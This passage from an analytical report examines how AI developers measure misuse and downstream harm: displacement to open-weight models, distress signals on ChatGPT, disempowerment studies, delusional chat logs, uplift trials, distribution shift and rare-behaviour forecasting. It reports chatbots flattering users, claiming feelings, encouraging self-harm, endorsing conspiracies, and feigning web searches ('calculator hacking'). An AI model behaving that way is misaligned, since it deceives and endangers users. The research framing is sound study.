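Criminologists face the same problem when a town installs better locks or street lights, since burglars may go elsewhere. The largest body of evidence on this displacement comes from a 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, they reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a particular crime harder or riskier to commit. Of these, 102 included some check for displacement or its opposite, with 574 checks in total.

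Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 26% of the checks. In 27%, they found that crime also fell where the measure had not directly targeted it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the gains. This is good evidence against the common belief that blocking a crime only moves it.

It doesn't follow that 26% of AI misuse moves when a developer tightens its safeguards. The 26% is a share of checks, and each check recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement. A rate for AI would have to compare numbers of attackers:

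displacement rate = rise elsewhere / fall on the platform

If 250 attackers stop using a platform and 100 of them turn up elsewhere, the displacement rate is 40%. The safeguard has then stopped 150 people, although a developer relying on its own log would count 250. No study has measured this rate for an AI service.

There is reason to expect more displacement with AI than with burglary. A burglar who moves to another district has to travel and learn unfamiliar streets, while a scammer can download another model in an afternoon. The life-science platform that Anthropic banned had automated the switch. But people who were only curious may well give up after a refusal, as opportunistic thieves do when they find a locked door.

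The fall in untargeted crime may only partly carry over to AI misuse. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd attribute it partly to offenders who know that the risk has increased but are unsure how far the increase extends. Someone banned from Claude might likewise suspect, with some reason, that OpenAI has heard about it, since the two companies exchange tips. But a person who runs a model on a disconnected computer knows that no AI company is watching. Safeguards on one closed service may therefore discourage misuse of others without discouraging misuse of local models.

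### Inferring what happens on open-weight models

Nobody can directly monitor downloaded models, so Tse and colleagues suggest indirect methods. Developers could monitor the modified versions that people publish, share early warnings, and study abuse of comparable closed models to infer how people misuse open-weight ones. They concede that these methods do not close the gap in visibility.

Inferring open-weight misuse from closed services works only if the two groups of users want similar things. The reasons people have for leaving or staying suggest that they don't. Suppose 1,000 people want abuse images, for which a small local model is enough, and another 1,000 want to carry out attacks that need the strongest model. If 5% of the first group and 90% of the second use closed services, they divide like this:

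| | Closed services | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| People who want abuse images | 50 | 950 |
| People who want advanced attacks | 900 | 100 |
| Share who want abuse images | 5% | 90% |

An analyst who applied the closed services' proportions to open-weight models would expect 5% of the misuse of those models to involve abuse images, but the true figure is 90%.

The method is more useful for learning what kinds of misuse exist. If scammers on a closed service invent a new trick, other scammers can probably do the same with any open-weight model that is good enough. Developers get some warning because open-weight models lag behind closed ones. A trick that needed the strongest closed model in February might work on an open-weight model by summer. Refused requests also show what people would try on a model that didn't refuse. But the method can miss a kind of misuse, such as generating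 abuse images, that happens mostly on local models.

A developer of open-weight models could get a closer comparison from its own service. Z.AI gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then offered it more widely, including through its API, and published the weights last. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release because it lets developers look for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. Logs from before the weights are published cover the same model that people later download, which removes differences in model ability from the comparison. Differences between users can still distort it, because anyone planning a serious crime can wait a few weeks for the weights.

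## Studies of what happens after the conversation

Developers can't see what people do with a downloaded model, and even on their own services, their logs end when the conversation does. Downstream harm, which occurs after or outside the conversation that contributed to it, appears in the log only if the user returns and mentions it. Developers can still search for conversations that seem likely to lead to harm, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Other researchers have studied people who say a chatbot harmed them, or have run experiments in which they could measure the result themselves.

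### Warning signs on ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week and, separately, the share of messages that contain such signs. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the user shares into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's chief executive had recently given that total, as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

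| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added together, because some people show more than one of these signs. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

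A weekly figure isn't enough to work out how many people show these signs over a year. With 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning each week, the annual total could range from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people every week.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such low rates. It accepted some false alarms to catch more real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose only 0.02% of users truly show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users. It would flag 0.068% of users, almost the published figure, and nearly three-quarters of those flags would be wrong.

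Even a perfect count of warning signs would not show whether ChatGPT had made anyone worse. In any group of 800 million people, some are in crisis, and some of them will write about it to any person or chatbot that responds. To find out whether ChatGPT contributed, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

OpenAI also estimated that responses falling short of its guidelines had become 65% to 80% less common. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The reviewers agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

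These figures all measure the quality of what ChatGPT wrote. Doctors would call them surrogate outcomes, like measuring cholesterol instead of heart attacks. If the model gives someone a helpline number, the log shows the number but not whether the person called it. If the person then stops writing, the log looks the same whether they found help, got worse or switched to another chatbot.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

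In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, for a less obvious kind of harm. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

A transcript rarely shows what somebody values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion about a government plot. They also looked for users who handed moral judgements, personal decisions or actions over to Claude. They also rated four conditions that might make these problems more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence,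 and vulnerability such as an acute crisis.

A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model graded the rest for disempowerment potential, from "none" to "severe". If the grade was moderate or severe, it also checked for evidence that the harm had already happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. Sharma and colleagues call such harm "actualized" disempowerment.

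| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 0.3% |
| Evidence that a distorted belief had taken hold | 0.048% |
| Evidence of an action against the user's own values | 0.018% |
| Evidence of a distorted value judgement | None found |

Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions each appeared in less than 0.076% of conversations, but in more than 0.01%. Rates also varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. The overall rate could therefore fall just because more programmers had started using Claude.

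The evidence of actual harm consists of about 720 conversations involving false beliefs and 270 involving actions. Some users had sent a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude drafted, then returned to say that it didn't sound like them and that they regretted sending it. Others had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Most of these users still believed the theories, so they expressed no regret.

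Sharma and colleagues consider their rates of actual disempowerment a likely lower bound, because the method catches regret only if the user expresses it in the same conversation. The logs don't show what share of people who regretted an action said so to Claude. If one in ten did, the rate for actions would be 0.18%, and if only one in a hundred did, it would be 1.8%. The measured rates could also be too high, since a user who claims to have sent a message may be exaggerating or playing a role, and nobody checked.

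The same gap makes it harder to identify warning signs. Evidence of actual harm was more common among users who were emotionally attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. These users may have been in more danger, but people who feel close to a chatbot may also be more likely to tell it how things turned out, which would explain some of the difference.

User ratings cannot replace data on outcomes. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. A company that used ratings to find bad conversations would have marked many of these as successes. The share of such conversations in the feedback also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had changed or different people had started leaving feedback.

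For privacy reasons, the researchers analysed each conversation on its own. Someone who asked Claude to make one small decision in each of fifty conversations might look only mildly dependent in every one.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) started with 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and then collected their chat histories. Some answered a survey that the researchers publicised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and several had already appeared in news reports.

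The study covers very few people, but their chat histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 250 conversations per person. The researchers read samples of the logs to develop 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, then had a language model apply them to every message.

The chatbots flattered users in more than 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message, although this may be partly because people planning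 a long talk are more likely to send one.

The chatbots often responded badly to people in crisis. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which happened in 69 messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or enabled self-harm 9.9% of the time. When users wrote about violence towards others, the chatbots discouraged it in 16.7% of cases. The paper gives both 33% and 17% for how often they encouraged violence, and the 17% may be the discouragement figure repeated by mistake.

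Complete histories reveal behaviour that a study of separate conversations would miss. One user had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then spent months refining it and pasting it into many new conversations. An analyst with only one of those conversations would have seen a strange opening message but not the user's long effort to develop it.

Relatives, journalists and the participants themselves also gave Moore and colleagues some information about what had happened to the participants. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. The log of such a conversation ends the same way as one in which the user closes the app and goes to bed.

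The study also shows that automated labels can be unreliable for rare and sensitive messages. The model marked 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers who read them all confirmed only 82. For suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 of 81. Developers that avoid reading private conversations can't routinely correct labels this way. The researchers also didn't read all the messages the model hadn't marked, so they don't know how many cases it missed.

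### Why harmed users can't show how common harm is

The 19 participants had to recognise that something had gone wrong, find the study or the support group, and still have their chat logs. People who remain convinced of their delusions are unlikely to volunteer for a study of delusions. There may be many such people, since most users in Anthropic's data who had acted on a distorted belief still held it.

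The researchers then removed logs that weren't in English, were hard to process, or showed no evidence of delusions. The last exclusion makes sense for a study of delusional conversations, but it means that all the remaining logs show delusions because the researchers selected them that way. It also removes people who felt harmed by conversations that look ordinary, which is the harm a developer would find hardest to detect in its own logs.

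Suppose we want to know how dangerous it is for a chatbot to claim that it has feelings. The study found such claims in 18 of 19 harmful cases, but the risk to a user who sees one is

P(harm | claim) = P(claim | harm) × P(harm) / P(claim)

The study gives only the share of harmed users who saw such claims, 18/19, so its 19 logs are equally compatible with very different risks to users who see them. If one user in 10,000 comes to harm, the risk to a user who sees such claims is about 1 in 107 if 1% of unharmed users see them, and about 1 in 5,300 if half do.

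Researchers could narrow this down by collecting logs from similar people who used chatbots just as heavily and were not harmed. That comparison would show how much more often harmed users see such claims. It still wouldn't show how many people are harmed, because the researchers would have chosen the size of each group.

Samples of harmed people are much better for showing how harm develops. Their chat logs record the order of events, such as a user's romantic message followed by the chatbot's declaration of love. They also show which safeguards were present but failed. Several participants went through repeated crises, which led Moore and colleagues to doubt that offering crisis-line numbers is enough for everyone.

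Psychiatrists' case notes are another source of such cases. Moore and colleagues cite a search by Olsen and colleagues through a large collection of these notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role. Because the notes came from patients already in psychiatric care, the search doesn't depend on people volunteering for research about AI. But it misses anyone who never saw a psychiatrist, or whose psychiatrist didn't record their chatbot use.

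### Who donates their conversations

Researchers can also ask ordinary users for their logs. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Participants earned $4 for the survey and could earn another $20 by donating their chat history. Only 237 (21%) did so.

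The survey covered everyone, so the researchers could compare donors with people who kept their chats private. With other factors held constant, the odds of donating were about 50% higher for single people and about 17% lower for each extra point on the well-being scale. People who were more willing to tell chatbots personal things were more likely to donate. According to the paper's text, donors also used chatbots more intensely, but in its regression table, each one-unit rise in intensity is associated with 43% lower odds of donating.

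If the table is right, donated logs contain too many unhappy people and too few heavy users. The shortage of heavy users makes it harder to study the spirals that Moore and colleagues described, which built up over thousands of messages. Donors also chose which conversations to hand over and could delete sensitive passages first, so their worst conversations may be missing too.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with Heckman's method, which models who enters a sample before analysing the outcome. Their model of donation uses age, gender, relationship status and how long a person had used the service. It leaves out intensity of use and willingness to disclose, two of the strongest predictors of donation in their comparison. The main analysis uses the same background characteristics, so the correction lacks a factor that affects donation but not well-being. The researchers could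 have created one by offering some randomly chosen participants a larger bonus.

Combining a survey with chat logs reveals more than either does alone. Only 11.8% of participants said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship. Among participants who donated their logs, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' classifiers counted as companionship. The logs would give a developer a better idea than the survey of how people used the chatbots, while the survey added information about how those people were doing.

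People who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, whichever of the three measures the researchers used. The survey took place at one point in time, so this could mean that companion chatbots make people unhappy, that unhappy people seek them out, or both. In the full survey, heavier chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being, but that link disappeared in the analysis of donated chats, possibly because the sample was smaller or because of who chose to donate.

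Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, used both donated conversations and conversations held as part of a study. Users donated 553 transcripts from the companion services Character.AI and Replika, but only 145 remained after the researchers removed very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real life. A few very long transcripts dominate the remaining data. The mean length of the Replika transcripts is 564 turns, while the median is 30.

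For the other part, 110 people talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. The researchers had those conversations, so participants couldn't withhold embarrassing ones, although they knew that researchers were involved. Over that time, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. Each conversation might look acceptable in a log, and the change is visible only because the same people kept coming back.

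Chu and colleagues also had scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness, which a developer's logs don't include. They used the scores to measure the risks users already faced, and found tentative signs that GPT-4.1 asked high-risk users fewer questions. To learn whether the conversations helped or harmed users, researchers would need to measure the scores again afterwards and compare them with those of people who had talked to something else, or to nobody.

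### Experiments that measure the result

A randomised experiment can compare people who have a model with people who don't, which usage logs can't do. In biology, the quantity of interest is uplift, or how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other means available. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) measured uplift in a laboratory with 153 participants. They gave some participants access to mid-2025 AI models and let the rest use only the internet, then recorded who completed a core sequence of laboratory work.

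In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the two groups were about equal in size, that is four people and five people. The trial gives no sign that AI helped people finish, but too few finished to rule out a large effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, and 6 points higher would be nearly double the internet group's rate. The researchers would have needed about 630 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling.

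Logs of the same sessions would probably have looked more alarming, because they would have shown dozens of people asking for help with laboratory techniques and getting detailed answers. A classifier that rated those answers for technical usefulness might have scored many of them highly, but the logs would not have shown that nearly everyone failed in the laboratory. If analysts had learned of the four successes, they might well have credited the model, because the logs would not have included the five people who succeeded without it.

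The trial can't show how dangerous such conversations are in general, because a stronger model or a more skilled user might get a different result. But it does show why a count of dangerous-looking answers is a poor measure of uplift, since a good answer helps only if the person can carry it out and couldn't easily have found it elsewhere.

Logs may well understate how persuasive the model is. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

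An appeal for a good cause doesn't break any obvious rule, so a safety classifier would be unlikely to flag these conversations. The log would contain the arguments and perhaps a promise to give, but people can promise without giving, and the payment would normally happen somewhere else. The log also wouldn't contain the canvassers' conversations, which are needed to tell that the AI's results were unusual.

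Experiments provide this clarity but cover a narrower range of behaviour, because researchers choose the task and participants agree to take part. No ethics board would let researchers test whether a model helps people carry out a real attack, so the biology trial had to measure laboratory skills in people who had no wish to harm anyone. Logs record use by some people with harmful aims, which is one reason to keep studying logs.

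### People who never used the model

A conversation can affect people who took no part in it. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's most common potential distortions of reality concerned what other people were thinking or feeling. In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. If the user left, the partner was affected too, but the log doesn't include the partner's side of the story.

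Effects on employment can extend far beyond the conversation. Anthropic's Economic Index can show that Claude does more of some task than it used to, but not whether an employer then hired fewer people. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that it had previously "lacked visibility into Claude’s impact outside of user sessions", so in April it had launched a survey and invited a random sample of Claude users to take part.

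The company linked the answers of about 9,700 people to as many as 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June. One in ten thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year. Respondents were more worried about other people, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of job loss above 60%. The usage logs alone contained neither expectation.

The survey also has selection effects. It reached only Claude users, some of whom didn't respond, and Anthropic removed anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. Women made up 12% of the linked sample. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. Information about junior colleagues comes mostly from the opinions of people who work with them, and people who lost a job to AI and never used Claude could not be invited.

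These selection effects complicate one of the survey's more reassuring results. People who delegated whole tasks to Claude more often were also more optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Delegation may have helped them, or people who were already enthusiastic may have delegated more. Anthropic found that the pattern held after it accounted for how long people had used Claude, but accepts that prior enthusiasm could still explain it. Survivorship bias may also play a part, since the comparison didn't include people who had given up on Claude.

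Economists use employment data to study people outside the user base. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in an update to Stanford's "Canaries" research on AI and jobs, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement of workers. The young people behind the 19% gap are in the data whether they used AI constantly or not at all.

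The cause of the gap is harder to establish than its size. Anything that hurt all young workers equally would not produce the gap, because it would also have reduced employment among peers in less exposed occupations. But a shock specific to the exposed occupations could. For example, software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose, which would have hurt junior programmers even without chatbots. Employers may also have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work, before it could. In that case AI would have caused the gap, but logs of completed tasks would not show this.

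Usage data showing when each company adopted AI, and for which tasks, could help separate these explanations if researchers combined it with employment records. If AI is responsible, junior hiring should have fallen most at the companies that adopted it earliest, and the fall should have come after adoption. If interest rates are responsible, similar companies that never bought AI should have cut back just as much. A developer knows when its own customers adopted its AI, but no developer's usage logs cover the companies that never bought any.

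## Why current users do not stand for later deployments

Even if a developer recorded every conversation and learned how each one turned out, its records would describe only past use. Developers usually want to judge future use, often of a model they haven't released yet. A change in users, tasks or models, known as distribution shift, can make past records a poor guide to future use.

A formula separates the three kinds of change. If we sort users into kinds u and their tasks into kinds t, then

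harm rate = Σᵤ Σₜ P(u) × P(t | u) × h(t)

P(u) is the share of conversations that come from users of kind u, and P(t | u) is the share of those conversations that concern task t. h(t) is the chance that the model causes harm in a conversation about task t. New users change P(u), new habits and tools change P(t | u), and a new model changes h(t).

Suppose casual users account for 20% of conversations, half of their conversations are about health, and nobody else asks about health. If the model gives dangerous advice in one health conversation in 1,000, the rate across all conversations is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.001, or 10 per 100,000. A year later, casual users account for 40% of conversations, three quarters of theirs are about health, and a new model gives dangerous advice in one health conversation in 2,000. The overall rate is now 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.0005, or 15 per 100,000. The new model is half as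 likely to give dangerous advice in a health conversation, but an analyst who looked only at the overall rate would think it was worse than the old one.

### New users

ChatGPT's user base has broadened quickly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026, more than half of active users mainly wrote in a language other than English. The number of weekly users had grown fastest in Africa and Asia since July 2023. People over 35 also send a growing share of messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia, counting only users who gave their age.

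Such changes affect safety if a safeguard works less well for the new users. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of ChatGPT users. A classifier that worked well on last year's mostly English traffic could miss more in those languages, and last year's logs would contain few examples to test it on.

These figures come from OpenAI's Signals series, which excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI warns that the series therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. Some of the broadening may come from programmers switching to Codex and so leaving the dataset. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) describes that switch as likely.

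Claude's users have changed in a similar way. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of use on Claude.ai, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes some of this to students' winter holidays and some to an influx of casual users. Newcomers can't explain the whole rise in personal use, because in February 38% of conversations by people who had signed up a year earlier were personal, compared with 35% for all users in November.

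### New tasks and tools

People also find new uses for a model as they get used to it. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day than they had at first, and had tried twice as many kinds of task, though this second figure is a running total and could only rise. OpenAI took both figures from a sample of accounts opened between October 15, 2025 and May 1, 2026, with activity up to May 31. Only accounts opened by the end of November could have reached six months by then, so the figures describe only people who joined that autumn. OpenAI also left out banned users.

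Within weeks, a new tool can change what people do. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that after it released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April, messages about creating, analysing or finding media rose to 7.8% of the total, and to more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia. OpenAI could not have learned from its March logs how people would use or misuse the new image generator.

Trends in how people use a model can reverse. The January 2026 edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) tracks "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little discussion. Their share on Claude.ai rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. A straight line through the first two points would have predicted 44% for November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as persistent memory, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more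 collaboratively.

Some changes in usage matter more for safety than their size suggests. In Anthropic's API traffic, automated sales outreach (including drafting cold emails) and automated trading and market monitoring each at least doubled their share between November 2025 and February 2026. If many trading agents reacted to the same news in the same way, they could worsen a market fall. An analyst studying consumer chats from early 2025 would have had little reason to consider this risk.

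The biggest change is the move from chats to agents. Anthropic's June 2026 report found that when people used Claude to write blog posts and articles, the median conversation in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Across all kinds of output, Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code sessions, on a five-point scale. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks.

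Claude Code users' more frequent choice of stronger models doesn't explain the gap. When Anthropic compared only sessions that used Claude Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. The product therefore seems to change how people use the same model. Someone who reads 13 drafts can catch a mistake along the way that someone who writes one prompt may not see until the work is finished. Even if chat logs give an accurate error rate for chat, that rate could be a poor guide to how much damage the same errors would do in an agent's work.

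### New models on old conversations

A developer can isolate the effect of a new model by giving it old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user message, and had the newer model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. The users and tasks were the same, so any change in the rate of misbehaviour had to come from the model or from flaws in the simulation.

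The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its estimates were no better overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the graders found 35.2 after release.

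Williams and colleagues then measured how much of the error came from changes in traffic. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and from GPT-5.2's, and compared the rates. Switching conversations never changed a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. Most of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking arose because the simulation didn't reproduce the real product closely enough.

Even much older conversations gave useful estimates. Estimates based on WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. This is the best available evidence that past users can stand in for later ones, and it suggests that ordinary chat traffic changes slowly enough for rough forecasts of common misbehaviour.

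The evidence doesn't extend to large changes in what a model can do, as Williams and colleagues warn. If a new model can work unsupervised for a day, old chats won't contain requests for it to do so. Their main experiments also left out API, Enterprise and Codex traffic and any conversation with an attached file. A simulation of a million conversations also has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

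Calculator hacking shows why developers need to test the new model as well as study old logs. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no analysis of earlier models' replies could have found it. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated audit flagged the behaviour, which means OpenAI could have caught it beforehand.

### Who gets the strongest functions first

Developers now release some of their most dangerous functions in stages, so early logs cover only first-stage users. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, a cybersecurity programme that customers must apply to join. Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers came next, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

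Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes two tiers of Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models for defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers specialised models that refuse fewer risky requests. In November 2026, OpenAI released its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a limited number of Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that the release added identity and account security requirements.

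Logs from vetted testers are a misleading guide to public use because these testers mostly have permission to attack the systems they ask about. Suppose their accounts make 10,000 requests for working attacks, 10 of them from a thief using a stolen account. An analyst would conclude that 99.9% of such requests are harmless and might recommend allowing them. If attackers make 5% of these requests after a public release, the policy will help an attacker once in every 20 requests instead of once in every 1,000.

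The logs are more useful for studying the model's own mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. A professional tester knows which systems are in scope and is likely to notice if the model attacks another one. Such mistakes depend less on the user's motives, so findings from vetted testers are more likely to apply to other users.

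Staged access can also drive away defenders. The Vanguard USA cites complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If some of these researchers switch to open-weight models, OpenAI's logs will be missing defenders as well as attackers.

Anthropic has also been cautious with its Mythos-class models, and in June 2026 it was still holding its most capable model back from the wider public. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for these models, which gives it better records of their users but also affects who uses them. A law firm that can't let anyone else store its clients' documents may stay with an older model.

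### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

A model that passes every test may still fail after release simply because it receives far more queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a way to estimate this risk. The method starts with the elicitation probability, p, the chance that a given query produces a certain harmful behaviour. A model that refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000 would usually pass a single test, but repeated sampling can reveal that p is 1 in 10,000.

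The researchers convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier query. They rank the test queries by score, take the ten highest, and estimate the share S of all queries that would score higher than each of these. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line among the highest scores:

ln S = aψ + b

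They fit a and b to the ten points. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert ψ back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. A line through just these two points gives the following forecast:

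| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

The score rises by about 0.41 for every tenfold increase in queries. The test would probably have produced no harmful reply, but in a deployment with a million queries, a developer should expect at least one query that produces a harmful reply about once in 15 attempts.

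Small risks can also add up over many queries. If a model receives 100,000 queries and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk as well as the risk of the worst query.

To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

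All of these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they do not. They hoped that past queries would often represent future ones, but noted that attackers adapt and that users find new settings for more capable models.

A small change to the example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a new tool leads people to send a kind of query that succeeds half the time, and these make up one query in 50,000. Even if the tool already existed during testing, a sample of 1,000 queries would have a 98% chance of containing none of them. The forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 1 in 60, but the real traffic would have an 86% chance of including at least one query that succeeds half the time. If the tool arrived after the test, even a sample of a billion queries would have contained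 none of this kind.

### Later tests of the forecasts

Real users' prompts have proved harder to forecast than prompts from a single model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method of Jones and colleagues to WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 language models they tested.

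Schwarzer and Niekum drew their test and deployment prompts from the same collection, so no change in users caused these errors. They explain that a kind of prompt can be too rare to appear in the test but still appear in deployment. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues may have seen fewer underestimates because one model wrote all their queries for a given substance from the same instruction, which probably made the queries more alike than real people's prompts.

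No forecasting method can fix this if a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In an artificial game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version typically reduced it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts.

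Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 309 harmful requests, had another model write 25 rewordings of each, and estimated how likely several models were to answer them. They then randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to a test set and 70% to a deployment set. The test set reliably predicted the highest risk in the deployment set.

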